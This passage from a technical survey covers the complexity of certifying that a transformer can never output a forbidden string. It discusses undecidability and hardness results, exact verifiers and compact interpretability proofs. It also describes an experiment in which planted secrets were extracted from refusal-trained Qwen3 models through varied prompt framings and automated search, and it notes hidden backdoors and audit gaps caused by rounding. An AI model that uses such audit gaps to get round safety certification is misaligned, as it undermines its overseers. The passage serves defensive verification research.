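The question stays undecidable when the model works with only about $\log n$ bits per number on a text of $n$ tokens. Hardmax and the running totals are unusual, though, and Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange left open whether softmax would change the answer. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Counting Power of Transformers* that it doesn't, using models with two layers, one attention head per layer and no information about word order, in which every position attends to the whole text.

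Such a model can only count tokens, but it can multiply the counts. Suppose a text has three a's and two b's. Attention with equal scores averages over the text, which gives every position the share of b's, $2/5$. A ReLU network then sets this number to zero at every position that does not hold an a. A second averaging step gives $(3\times\tfrac25)/5=\tfrac35\times\tfrac25$, the product of the two shares. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues show that transformers can test any combination of polynomial inequalities in the counts.

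Certifying that a transformer accepts no text can require a theorem of number theory. Consider a transformer that accepts a text if it contains at least one b and the square of the number of a's is twice the square of the number of b's. It accepts nothing, because $\sqrt2$ is irrational. Yuri Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, which is Hilbert's tenth problem. Whether certification is decidable for a single softmax layer is still open.

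A language model also takes its own output as input, which adds another source of undecidability. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) prove in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* that softmax transformers can carry out any computation if they write intermediate steps and use position information based on the distance between tokens. So if output length is unlimited, no algorithm can always tell whether such a model will ever write a given token, even for a single known prompt. Such an algorithm could also tell whether any program eventually stops, which is impossible.

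Real models store every number in a fixed number of bits, which makes the question decidable. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange consider encoders with fixed-width numbers, softmax or hardmax, and position information that repeats after some period. If such an encoder accepts any text, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the encoder's size, because one can cut pieces out of a longer text without changing the result. This bound puts the question in NEXPTIME, and trying all texts up to that length would settle it. With arbitrary position information, the question is still decidable but NEXPTIME-hard.

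*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that the same question is EXPSPACE-complete for transformers with unique-hard attention, in which each position attends only to the highest-scoring position. Ties go to the leftmost or rightmost candidate, and a layer may hide all earlier or all later positions. The result holds even if the numbers are integers with a fixed number of bits.

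This is because the shortest input that a small transformer accepts can be very long. In one example, a short program that a transformer can imitate accepts only texts that list every four-bit number in order, each followed by a letter and a separator. The shortest such text has $16\times6=96$ symbols. With 40-bit numbers the program is still small, but the shortest text has about $4.6\times10^{13}$ symbols. Other constructions need texts of doubly exponential length, about $2^{2^{cN}}$ symbols for a transformer whose size is polynomial in $N$.

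This exceeds the exponential length limit that Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange prove for fixed-width encoders. The results probably differ because leftmost and rightmost attention can follow the order of tokens throughout a text, whereas those encoders depend only on how many times each token occurs at each point of the repeating period.

### Prompts of at most n tokens

A deployed model reads a limited number of tokens, and a certificate for short prompts has an even lower cap. This leaves finitely many prompts, so the question is decidable for every kind of transformer that a computer can run. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange show that its difficulty depends on how the cap $n$ is written. The question is NP-complete if $n$ is in unary, as a row of $n$ strokes, and NEXPTIME-complete if $n$ is in binary. Both results assume that the class of transformers includes the hardmax encoders described above.

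The notation for the cap matters because theorists measure running time against the length of the input. A cap of one million takes 20 binary digits, so a prompt that proves "yes" can be far longer than the cap's binary form. Unary is the natural choice for short prompts, because a cap of ten takes ten strokes, which add almost nothing to the description of a model with millions of weights.

Feng and Stiller prove related results for any model that generates its full output in polynomial time. A second program, the judge, decides whether an output counts as a leak. The judge can cover any paraphrases or encodings it can recognise in polynomial time. Running the model and then the judge checks a leaking prompt in polynomial time. Deciding whether a leaking prompt exists is NP-complete, and certifying that none exists is co-NP-complete.

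The proof encodes a logic problem called 3-SAT in the model. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to each variable satisfies a list of conditions, each an "or" of at most three variables or their negations. The model interprets the prompt as an assignment and outputs the secret only if all conditions hold. Suppose the conditions are "$x_1$ or $x_2$", "$x_1$ or not $x_2$", "not $x_1$ or $x_2$" and "not $x_1$ or not $x_2$". Each of the four possible assignments violates one of them, so no prompt produces the secret. With 300 variables there are about $2\times10^{90}$ assignments. Some methods avoid trying most of them, but the worst-case time of every known method grows exponentially with the number of variables.

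Most researchers doubt that NP and co-NP are equal. If they are not, co-NP-completeness also implies that no proof system gives every unreachable output a certificate of polynomial length that a program can check in polynomial time. Some outputs would need longer certificates, however much time was available to find them.

The model in this argument is an arbitrary circuit, but Feng and Stiller also construct a single transformer whose weights never change and put the puzzle in the fixed text before the prompt. The transformer checks the prompt, a string of zeros and ones, step by step in its own output and then writes an answer token. Certifying that no prompt leads to the leak token is still co-NP-complete, so the fixed text $x_0$ alone can make certification hard. They built this transformer by hand. Unlike ordinary transformers, it splits attention evenly among the top-scoring positions,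 and its numerical precision grows with the length of the text.

Choosing a defence is harder than certifying one. Suppose an engineer wants to change a model, within a size limit, so that no prompt causes a leak and a list of harmless prompts still gets the required answers. Feng and Stiller prove that deciding whether such a change exists is complete for $\Sigma_2^p$, the class of questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every reply?"

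All these results assume that an algorithm can recognise a forbidden output. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) considers a filter on a model that can write every finite string. A filter that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one exists exactly when an algorithm can tell the two kinds apart. No such algorithm exists in general for a rule about what a program does when run. If the length of outputs is limited, such an algorithm always exists because it can use a finite list of the forbidden strings, although nobody may know how to write that list.

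### When the model samples its output

With sampled decoding, each prompt leaks with some probability, and a certificate has to show that this probability stays below a threshold for every prompt. Feng and Stiller model the randomness as a string of $m$ coin flips, so the probability is the share of the $2^m$ strings that lead to a leak. Even for one prompt, deciding whether this share exceeds one half is complete for PP, the class of questions about whether more than half of the random outcomes of a polynomial-time computation give "yes". Certifying the bound for all prompts is complete for $\text{co-NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$, which is co-NP with an oracle that answers PP questions instantly. The same holds for every fixed rational threshold strictly between 0 and 1.

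The extra difficulty comes from random tokens that the model reads back. If a model is deterministic except for drawing its last token at random, a verifier can add up the probabilities of the forbidden tokens in a table, and certification returns to co-NP. If the model draws 40 tokens in a row from two candidates each, a single prompt has $2^{40}$, or about a trillion, possible outputs, and each may lead to a different ending. When only a few positions have more than one candidate, a verifier can still check every output.

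Sampling helps if no prompt's probability is close to the threshold. If every prompt is at least 0.1 above or below it, drawing 100 outputs from a given prompt misclassifies it with probability at most $e^{-2}\approx0.14$, and more draws reduce this. Sampling removes the need for counting, but one must still search over the prompts.

### One attention head that can be certified exactly

These hardness results do not apply to some restricted models. In one such model, a single attention head at the last position averages over the prompt, and the model chooses between two answer tokens by comparing the average with a constant. In a small example, the prompt has two positions, each holding token A or B. The model outputs the target if the weighted mean of the values is above 0.9, so the readout is the mean minus 0.9. The table gives the weights before normalisation.

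| Position | Token | Weight $b$ | Value $v$ | $b\,(v-0.9)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 0 | −0.9 |
| 1 | B | 3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | A | 2 | 0.2 | −1.4 |
| 2 | B | 1 | 0.4 | −0.5 |

The total weight is positive, so multiplying by it does not change the sign of the readout:

$$\frac{b_1v_1+b_2v_2}{b_1+b_2}-0.9>0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad b_1(v_1-0.9)+b_2(v_2-0.9)>0 .$$

Each term on the right depends on only one position, so one can maximise the terms separately. The largest total is $0.3-0.5=-0.2$, which is negative, so no prompt produces the target. The cruder argument that a weighted mean cannot exceed its largest value does not prove this, because the largest value is 1 and the threshold is 0.9. The highest mean that any of the four prompts reaches is 0.85, with B at both positions. For $N$ positions with two possible tokens at each, the method covers $2^N$ prompts by computing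 $2N$ terms.

Ataei's exact test for a single head of GPT-2 uses the same algebra. Feng and Stiller extend it to models with earlier layers, provided that these layers are local, which means that each position attends only to the last $w$ positions, including its own. After $D-1$ local layers, the vector at a position depends on at most

$$R=1+(D-1)(w-1)$$

tokens. Two local layers with a window of three tokens give $R=5$. The weight and value at each position then depend on five tokens, and neighbouring positions share four of them, so one cannot choose the best tokens for each position separately.

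Their algorithm instead moves through the prompt from left to right. For every possible string of the last $R-1$ tokens, it stores only the highest total so far, because earlier tokens cannot affect any later term. Adding a token completes the window, so the algorithm can compute the new position's term exactly. The last position's query depends on the final window, so the algorithm repeats this for every possible final window. It can also restrict the prompts to a pattern, such as a fixed template with some free positions.

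The running time grows polynomially with the length of the prompt and exponentially with $R$. With a fixed vocabulary, it stays polynomial if $R$ grows no faster than the logarithm of the length. The base of the exponential grows with the size of the vocabulary, which is a problem for real vocabularies. A model that reads 30 different characters has 24 million possible windows of length five, while one with 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion of length two.

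A better algorithm probably can't avoid the exponential growth. Feng and Stiller prove that, under the exponential-time hypothesis, no algorithm for these models runs in time $2^{o(R)}$ times a polynomial, where $o(R)$ is any quantity that grows more slowly than $R$. The hypothesis is the widely held assumption that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables.

The restriction to two answer tokens is also essential. Let $o$ be the weighted mean and give three tokens the logits $0$, $\ell-o$ and $o-u$. The first token then wins exactly when $o$ lies between $\ell$ and $u$. If all weights are equal and each position offers either 0 or some number of its own, deciding whether the mean can land in a narrow interval amounts to deciding whether some of the numbers add up to a given total, which is the NP-complete subset-sum problem. The one-head algorithm can still show that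 a single rival always beats the target, but, as with the earlier verifiers, this check can fail even when the target is unreachable.

### Two heads or two global layers

With two heads, the readout is a sum of two fractions with different denominators. Clearing the denominators gives products of terms from different positions, so neither separate maximisation nor the left-to-right algorithm works as before.

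Feng and Stiller use this to encode the partition problem, which asks whether one can split a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Each number gets one position, and the token there, 0 or 1, assigns it to a group. Writing 1 raises the position's weight in one head and lowers it in the other. If $\nu$ is the share of the total in group 1, the readout is

$$f=\frac45-\frac{q}{q+1+\nu}-\frac{q}{q+2-\nu},$$

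where $q$ is slightly below 1. The two fractions have the smallest sum when $\nu=\tfrac12$, and $q$ is set so that $f$ is positive only there. For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the equal split gives $f\approx0.0017$, and the nearest unequal ones give $f\approx-0.0019$. Certifying that $f$ is never positive therefore means proving that the list has no equal split, which is co-NP-complete.

The guaranteed margin in this construction shrinks with the square of the numbers' sum. For a sum of $10^{20}$, it is about $5\times10^{-42}$, far too small for 32-bit arithmetic to detect in a readout of this kind. If the largest possible readout is known to be either at least a given $\gamma$ or at most $-\gamma$, an approximate method can tell which for any fixed number of heads in time polynomial in $1/\gamma$, though the exponent may grow with the number of heads. If the number of heads can grow with the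 problem, certification is co-NP-hard again, even when the margin is not tiny. This second hardness result is the more serious obstacle for real models with many heads because it does not depend on extreme precision.

Two global layers, in which each position can attend to all earlier ones, make certification hard with only one head each. Here Feng and Stiller use the maximum-cut problem, which asks whether one can divide the points of a network into two groups so that at least $K$ of its links run between the groups. Each point gets one token, 0 or 1. For every pair of points, the first layer computes two summaries at reserved positions after the prompt, with denominators that depend on $z$, the number of ones among the pair's two tokens. Add the two summaries of a linked pair, multiply by 1,000 and subtract 20, and the result is

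$$-20-\frac{300}{z+3}+\frac{480}{z+4},$$

which is 0 for $z=0$, 1 for $z=1$ and 0 for $z=2$. The result is therefore 1 exactly when the link runs between the groups. The second layer averages all the summaries. The readout then subtracts a constant, which also removes the 20 for each link, and is positive if at least $K$ links run between the groups. (Small corrections from the other tokens are too weak to change the sign.)

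Each token now affects many summaries, so maximising the summaries one at a time gives the wrong answer. In a triangle, any one of the three links can run between the two groups, so separate maximisation gives a total of 3. But two of the three points must be in the same group, so at most two links can run between the groups at once. The target $K=3$ is therefore unreachable, but a verifier that treats the summaries separately cannot certify this.

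This construction has no MLPs or layer normalisation, and it uses a fixed vocabulary and numbers of only about $\log n$ bits for $n$ points. Its margin shrinks only polynomially with the size of the network, so the hardness does not come from extreme precision. Ordinary language models have more global layers than this construction.

### What worst-case hardness leaves open

A hardness theorem covers a family of models, but it can hold even if only some of them are hard. The hard models above have puzzles written into their weights or their fixed text. Feng and Stiller state that their results do not classify any particular trained model, and their experiments with secrets planted in trained models do not test the theorems. Certifying trained models may be much easier than the worst case.

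A trained model could also be hard to certify. Suppose the fixed text instructs a capable chatbot to write a secret if the user's zeros and ones satisfy a long list of conditions. To the extent that the chatbot follows the instruction correctly, certifying that the secret is unreachable means proving that the conditions have no solution. Few operators would write such an instruction, but the example requires no special weights. Researchers have also shown, under cryptographic assumptions, that a model's builder can hide behaviour in it that others cannot feasibly detect or trigger.

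Worst-case hardness does not rule out success on particular instances of moderate size. Liao and colleagues ran an exact search on their lane-departure transformer that took only minutes on average, although its yes-or-no variables have about $2^{2500}$ combinations. How such searches scale on trained language models is an empirical question.

Verifiers based on bound propagation avoid the theorems in another way, by giving up completeness. The theorems apply to methods that always reach the right answer, and Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange point out that incomplete methods remain possible. A sound verifier that may return "undecided" can run in polynomial time. Unless P equals NP, every sound verifier that runs in polynomial time leaves some unreachable outputs undecided. Splitting the prompts into ever smaller groups would settle these cases but can take exponential time.

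The theorems also imply little about any one fixed prompt length. Feng and Stiller note that, for a fixed vocabulary of $V$ tokens and at most $k$ added tokens, trying every prompt takes $V^k$ runs, up to a small factor, and each run takes polynomial time. In complexity theory this counts as tractable for fixed $k$, even for ten-token prompts, which are too numerous to run in practice.

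## Exhaustive checks and proofs for small models

For very short prompts, it is feasible to run the model on every one, and the result is exact. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and assuming the model and hardware can process 10,000 prompts a second, checking every one-token prompt takes 5 seconds, every two-token prompt about 2.9 days, and every three-token prompt about 400 years.

| Prompt length | Number of prompts | Time |
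|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 50,000 | 5 seconds |
| 2 tokens | 2.5 billion | 2.9 days |
| 3 tokens | $1.25\times10^{14}$ | about 400 years |
| 4 tokens | $6.25\times10^{18}$ | about 20 million years |

A thousand such computers would finish the three-token prompts in about five months but need 20,000 years for the four-token ones. Prompts with the same first tokens can share part of the computation, which reduces the work per run, but every extra token still multiplies the number of runs by 50,000.

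A complete sweep produces the set of all reachable outputs, so it certifies that no prompt in the sweep produces any string missing from that set. Because the sweep generates the model's full answers, a program can also check them for any property, such as a phone number that appears after a polite introduction. If only one target matters, the sweep can drop every prompt whose first output token differs from the target's.

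To get past three tokens, a proof has to cover many prompts at once, and for that it needs facts about the weights.

### A model that finds the largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested proofs of model performance on transformers small enough that each proof could be compared with the exact answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights which algorithm it carries out. Each model reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. It has one attention layer with one head, no MLP, no layer normalisation and about 8,300 weights. There are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The researchers trained 151 models from different random starting points, and on average these were right on 99.92% of all inputs.

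Each proof shows that a model's accuracy over all inputs is at least some number $b$. It consists of a program that computes $b$ from the weights and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, the program's result never exceeds the true accuracy. The argument is short, so the length of the proof is essentially the number of arithmetic operations in one run of the program. Gross and colleagues compared 102 such programs: brute force, a "cubic" one whose number of operations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, and 100 variants that use fewer operations.

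| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy, mean of 151 models |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 0.9531 |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick described below | $2^{21}$ | 0.349 |

The brute-force count of 8 million operations per input looks too high, since a direct run of so small a model should take tens of thousands. On that estimate, the cubic proof still takes roughly 10,000 times fewer operations than brute force, rather than the 4 million times fewer that the table implies.

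### How understanding the attention head removes cases

The logits of these models are the sum of a term from the residual connection, which depends only on the last number in the input, and the attention head's weighted average over all four numbers.

Gross and colleagues found that the head's attention score for a number rises by about 1.24 each time the number increases by 1, almost regardless of the last number in the input. A number therefore gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by 1. The head then copies the number it attends to by raising that number's logit above the others. For the input 3, 40, 38, 12, the number 40 gets about 92% of the attention, 38 gets nearly all the rest, and the model outputs 40.

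The cubic proof only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one more. For a given largest number, last number and wrong answer, the wrong answer wins exactly when a sum with one term for each number in the input is positive, as in Ataei's exact test for a single head. The residual contribution only changes a constant in this sum, because the last number is fixed. Replacing all the other numbers with the one that has the largest term therefore cannot lower the sum. If the model is right on every input made by such a replacement, it is also right on the original input. There are about 87,000 combinations of the three numbers, each with a few possible counts of the third. The order of the numbers has a small effect on the scores, and the proof assumes the worst order.

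This shortcut loses some accuracy. For example, 40 gets about 77% of the attention in the input 39, 5, 40, 12, but only 63% in one of the simplified inputs, which contains 39 twice. If the model fails on the simplified input, the proof counts the original as an error too, even though the model may get the original right.

The sub-cubic proof does rely on the algorithm. Attention rises so steeply with the size of a number that all numbers well below the largest are nearly interchangeable. With a largest number of 40 and a chosen gap of 3, the proof treats the numbers from 0 to 37 as one case. It gives this case the most harmful attention score and the most harmful logit contribution among those 38 numbers, even if the two come from different numbers, so one check replaces 38. Inputs that contain 38 or 39 count as errors, so among the $40^3$ inputs that end in 40 and contain no other 40, the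 proof can certify at most $38^3$, or 86%.

### Why the unexplained remainder must take its worst value

Any such description of a network is approximate and leaves a remainder of small matrix entries that fit no pattern. In an experiment, one can set part of the remainder to zero and see whether the model still works. When Gross and colleagues removed the effect of position on the attention scores, average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993. A proof cannot drop the remainder in this way, because the remainder may matter on an untested input, so the proof has to assume that it takes the most harmful value.

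How loose the bound is depends on how the proof splits the computation. Suppose one contribution to a margin is $y$ and another is $-y$ plus a tiny correction, where $y$ ranges from 0 to 10, so their sum is always close to zero. A proof that minimises the two separately gets about $0+(-10)=-10$, because it uses $y=0$ in the first and $y=10$ in the second. If the proof first moves the average of the first contribution at each $y$ to the second, the large terms cancel and only the correction remains. This averaging accounts for the rise from 0.349 to 0.702 in the table. It works for the same reason as subtracting a common offset from the value vectors before bounding the attention weights.

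The remainders lower the certified accuracy much more when they pass through several matrices. The table of attention scores between all pairs of numbers is a product of four matrices: the embeddings, the query matrix, the key matrix and the embeddings again. This product is very nearly a rank-one matrix, meaning a single column multiplied by a single row, and its main component is about 620 times as large as the next one. A proof that keeps the rank-one part and bounds the rest certifies an accuracy of 0.675.

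One could try to save more work by replacing each of the four matrices with its own rank-one part. Each matrix is the sum of that part and a remainder, so the product expands into 16 terms, 15 of which contain at least one remainder. Unless the proof multiplies these out in full, it limits only the size of each remainder, not its direction, and must assume that every remainder points where the next matrix stretches it most. In 32 dimensions, a random unit vector typically has a component of only about 0.18 in any given direction, so this assumption can overstate the effect 5.7 times. If that happened at each of the three multiplications, the bound would be 180 times too high.

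In the experiment, the bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the resulting accuracy bound was trivial. Interval bounds grow through the layers of a deep network for a similar reason. Gross and colleagues speculate that many networks have no short explanation of why random errors don't accumulate. If they are right, even a network whose main algorithm people understand may have no short proof of good behaviour, because the difficulty is in the unstructured part.

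### From average accuracy to every input

An accuracy of at least 0.9531 allows errors on as many as 787,000 of the 16.8 million inputs. The true average accuracy is 0.9992, or about 13,000 errors, so the statement "this model always outputs the largest number" is false for a typical model and cannot be proved. A lower bound on average accuracy implies correctness on every input only if it exceeds $1-1/64^4$, or about 0.99999994.

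Averages also give little weight to the inputs that an attacker would choose. In a typical model, the copying step is unreliable for numbers below about 7. Only 2,401 inputs (0.014% of the total) consist entirely of such numbers, so a model that got all of them wrong could still be more than 99.98% accurate.

The proofs do contain claims about every input within a group, though. The program sorts the inputs into groups and tries to prove that the model is right on every member of each group. If it cannot, it counts the whole group as errors. Gross and colleagues point out that one can therefore bound the accuracy for any other distribution of inputs by weighting the groups differently. To certify that an output is unreachable, every group would have to pass, but the property to prove would be weaker. For each input, some other number must score higher than the forbidden one, whereas accuracy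 requires the correct number to score higher than all 63 others. The experiments by Gross and colleagues cover only accuracy.

The method also works well on longer inputs. The researchers trained further models to find the largest of 5, 10 and 20 numbers, and the cubic proof gave average bounds of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4% in under two minutes. With 20 numbers there are about $10^{36}$ inputs, and brute force would take about $2^{148}$ operations, which they estimate is $2^{70}$ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof may also be practical for a large vocabulary. The number of operations grows as $V^3k^2$, which is about $10^{16}$ for $V=50{,}000$ and $k=10$. If the constant factor is modest, a single modern graphics processor could do this in minutes or hours. As with Ataei's test, the difficulty is adding a second layer.

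### Attempts on larger models

Researchers have since applied proofs of this kind to other networks, mostly to measure how well they understand them. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) did this in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, for networks trained to combine two elements of a group, as in adding hours on a clock face. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a more detailed explanation of these networks gave a tighter bound from a proof of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to grade any causal explanation of a network, since a more faithful explanation should give a tighter bound or a shorter proof.

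*Interactions between crosscoder features* also takes a step towards language models, with a proof procedure tested on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes short English stories. Gross and colleagues had to construct their proofs by hand, and the new procedure would build them from a crosscoder. This is a second network, trained to rewrite the model's internal vectors at many layers as combinations of a few entries, called features, from one shared list. Let $a^l$ be the model's vector after layer $l$, $r^l$ the crosscoder's reconstruction of it, and $f^l$ the computation in that layer. Then

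$$\|a^l-r^l\|\ \le\ K_l\,\|a^{l-1}-r^{l-1}\|+\|f^l(r^{l-1})-r^l\| ,$$

where $K_l$ is the most that layer $l$ can stretch any distance. The first term carries the old error forward and the second adds a new one. If every layer doubles distances and adds a new error of 1, the total after four layers is 15.

The procedure also needs a bound on the new error that is quick to compute. In the MLP layers, it keeps only the strongest feature's effect on each hidden unit and counts the effects of all the others as remainder. With an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for only 30% of a hidden unit's total input from features, on average. Adding a penalty to the crosscoder's training raised this to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and to 80% with reconstruction errors about 20% larger.

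Even so, the bounds are informative only within a single MLP layer. They are vacuous for the whole model, and the paper describes the procedure as not yet practical for large models. The procedure bounds the model's average loss on a given dataset, so even a tight bound would not cover prompts outside that dataset.

### Planted secrets and complete lists of prompts

An auditor who wants exact answers about a large model can restrict the prompts instead of the model. Feng and Stiller did this in the experiments that accompany their theorems in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*. They invented 16-character secrets, linked each to a project name, and trained language models first to remember the secrets and then to refuse requests for them. The complete checks cover two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion weights, at three levels of refusal training and with eight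 secrets each, for a total of 48 pairs of a model version and a secret.

The 4,096 prompts for each pair covered every combination of eight role framings, eight kinds of request, eight output formats and eight forms of pressure. The model answered each prompt with greedy decoding, in at most 256 tokens. An answer counted as a leak if it contained the whole secret, even with spaces or punctuation between the characters or in base64, a common text encoding. When the models ran on one prompt at a time, 30 pairs leaked on at least one prompt and 18 never did, which amounts to a certificate for those 18 pairs on the 4,096 prompts.

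Because the full answer is available, one can calculate what a smaller audit would have missed. If $w$ of the $N=4{,}096$ prompts leak, a random selection of $B$ prompts misses all of them with probability

$$\binom{N-w}{B}\Big/\binom{N}{B}.$$

| Leaking prompts | Chance that 256 random prompts miss them all | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 3,892 |
| 7 | 64% | 1,426 |
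| 20 | 27% | 569 |

An audit of 256 random prompts would, on average, find no leaks in 41.06% of the 30 leaking pairs, or about 12 pairs. Most of these misses come from the 13 pairs with seven or fewer leaking prompts. The number of leaking prompts per pair ranged from 1 to 722, so finding a leak in one pair does not reliably predict finding one in another.

Feng and Stiller also tested a rule that favours prompts similar to those that have already leaked. With 256 prompts, it typically found 28% of a pair's leaking prompts, compared with 6% for random selection, but it still missed every leak for about 43% of pairs. The rule did not help find the first leak, because until then it had no leaking prompts to compare others with. A single leak is enough to rule out a certificate, so finding the first one matters most.

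On 30 pairs, the researchers could compare the complete check of the listed prompts with an automated search that was free to write its own. The search failed within 256 attempts on 15 of these pairs, but ten of the 15 leaked on some prompt in the list. The search also recovered the secret from one pair that had not leaked on any of the 4,096 prompts in the one-at-a-time run, so a certificate for 4,096 templates does not extend to every prompt of the same length.

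### Rounding and the order of computation

Feng and Stiller also ran the complete check on groups of eight prompts at a time, the usual way to make full use of a graphics processor. In this run, 31 of the 48 pairs leaked instead of 30. The one pair whose verdict changed leaked on a single prompt, and it was the pair whose secret the automated search had recovered. The two runs disagreed on whether a prompt leaked in 342 of 196,608 cases, which is 0.17% of all cases but 13% of those in which at least one run leaked.

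A second one-at-a-time run, with the same prompts in the same order, reproduced every output exactly, so chance does not explain the difference. Among the original models without planted secrets, however, about a third of the outputs differed between the batched and one-at-a-time runs. Because the two kinds of run used different code and the batched run was never completely repeated, it is unclear how much of the difference comes from batching itself.

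Rounding is the likely mechanism. These models store numbers in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. As a result, $(256+1)+1$ gives 256, because each 1 is lost in rounding, while $256+(1+1)$ gives 258. Software that handles eight prompts together pads the shorter ones to equal length and may add numbers in a different order, which changes the logits slightly. If the two highest logits are almost equal, this change can make the model write a different token, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

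A proof about real numbers shows that $M_k$, the largest margin any prompt achieves, is negative in exact arithmetic, but the deployed system rounds its results and computes a slightly different function for each way of running it. A certificate for the deployed system has to show that $M_k\le-\eta$, where $\eta$ is at least as large as the rounding error in the margin under every order of computation the software may use. The verifier's own calculation also needs an allowance for rounding error, as in Ataei's bounds for GPT-2. Gross and colleagues describe both allowances for their accuracy proofs but leave computing them for later. They expect existing methods to be able to do it.

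Bounding the rounding error could be difficult for a large model. When a computer adds $n$ numbers one after another, the standard worst-case limit on the error is $(n-1)\,u$ times the sum of their absolute values, where $u$ is the largest relative error of one rounding. For 768 numbers, this factor is about 3 in bfloat16 ($u=2^{-8}$), which makes the limit useless, but 0.00005 in 32-bit arithmetic ($u=2^{-24}$). Processors usually keep running totals in a more precise format than bfloat16, so the practical figure depends on the hardware. The errors then pass through every later layer, where a proof must also assume the worst case.

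Exhaustive checks already include the effects of rounding, but only for the way the model ran during the check. An operator who processes requests in batches would run an attacker's prompt together with other users' prompts, which can change the rounding, and nobody can try every combination. One solution is to deploy the model exactly as it ran in the check, with the same hardware, software and batch arrangement. Another is to record the gap between the two highest logits at every step of every answer. If every gap is larger than the greatest possible effect of rounding, any other order of computation gives the same text. Feng and Stiller compared only the finished outputs, not the logits, so their data do not show how many of the 18 clean pairs would pass this stricter test.

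## What the last layer and counting arguments rule out

A transformer turns its final hidden vector $h$ into logits with a single matrix multiplication, which is simple enough to analyse exactly even in very large models. A verifier can ignore the prompt and all earlier layers and let $h$ be any vector of $d$ numbers. This is a crude over-approximation, but it includes every final vector that a prompt of any length can produce, after any fixed text. If a token never ranks first for any $h$, greedy decoding can't output any string that contains it.

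### Tokens that can never rank first

The logit of token $t$ is $w_t\cdot h$, where $w_t$ is row $t$ of the output matrix. Some models add a constant $b_t$, called a bias. In a model without biases, suppose that $w_t$ is a weighted average of the other tokens' vectors:

$$w_t=\sum_{i\ne t}p_i\,w_i,\qquad p_i\ge0,\quad \sum_{i\ne t}p_i=1 .$$

If $w_t$ is a weighted average of the other tokens' vectors, meaning it lies in their convex hull, then for any $h$ the logit of $t$ is the same weighted average of the other logits. An average never exceeds the largest number in it, so $t$ can at best tie for first place. If $w_t$ lies outside the hull, a hyperplane separates it from the other vectors, and a vector $h$ perpendicular to that hyperplane, pointing toward the side containing $w_t$, ranks $t$ first.

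For example, take four tokens with two-dimensional vectors, A at $(0,2)$, B at $(-2,-1)$, C at $(2,-1)$ and D at $(0,0.2)$. Since $D=0.4A+0.3B+0.3C$, D lies inside the triangle formed by the others and never ranks first, but it can rank second. With $h=(0,1)$ the logits are 2, −1, −1 and 0.2, so a system that samples from the two highest-scoring tokens could output D.

Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020), in *Stolen Probability*, showed that the probabilities of words on the hull limit the probability of a word inside it. One can work out the limit from the weights. Softmax gives $t$ a probability of at most

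$$\frac{1}{1+e^{H}},\qquad H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i ,$$

which for D is 25.2%, whatever the layers before it compute.

To test a token, one asks whether any $h$ satisfies

$$(w_i-w_t)\cdot h+(b_i-b_t)<0\qquad\text{for every } i\ne t .$$

These inequalities are linear, so solving a linear program gives either a solution or a proof that none exists. For D they are $1.8h_2<0$, $-2h_1-1.2h_2<0$ and $2h_1-1.2h_2<0$. Multiplying them by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and adding the results gives $0<0$, which is impossible. The three multipliers are therefore a complete certificate that no solution exists, and it can be checked by hand.

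With biases, a token can be unreachable even if the inequalities have a solution. If D has a bias of 1 and the others have none, D ranks first only inside a triangle around $h=(0,0)$ with corners at about $(0,-0.83)$, $(0.83,0.56)$ and $(-0.83,0.56)$. If a model's final vectors are all longer than 1.1, none of them lies in that triangle, so D is unreachable.

Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, handle biases by assuming that every coordinate of $h$ is between −100 and 100. Their linear program looks for the largest ball inside the region where token $t$ has the highest logit. It has one inequality for every other token in the vocabulary, which made it too slow to run on every token, so they first try a quick search. The search starts from $h=w_t$. If another token $i$ has the highest logit there, the search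 reflects $h$ across the hyperplane where $t$ and $i$ tie, and repeats this up to 2,500 times. Finding any $h$ that ranks $t$ first proves that $t$ can have the highest logit, so they run the linear program only on tokens for which the search fails.

### Which trained models have such tokens

Demeter and colleagues found words that could never rank first in small recurrent language models, though the effect faded as the dimension grew to 200. Their test was approximate. According to Grivas and colleagues, it was nearly always right when it flagged a word, but in ten dimensions it missed about a third of the words that an exact method found.

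Grivas and colleagues then ran their exact test on 150 public models.

| Models | Number tested | Models with tokens that can never rank first |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, including BERT and GPT-2 | 7 | 0 |
| Helsinki translation models | 32 | 13 |
| Facebook translation models | 4 | 0 |
| Edinburgh translation models | 82 | 0 |
| Bergamot translation models | 25 | 0 |

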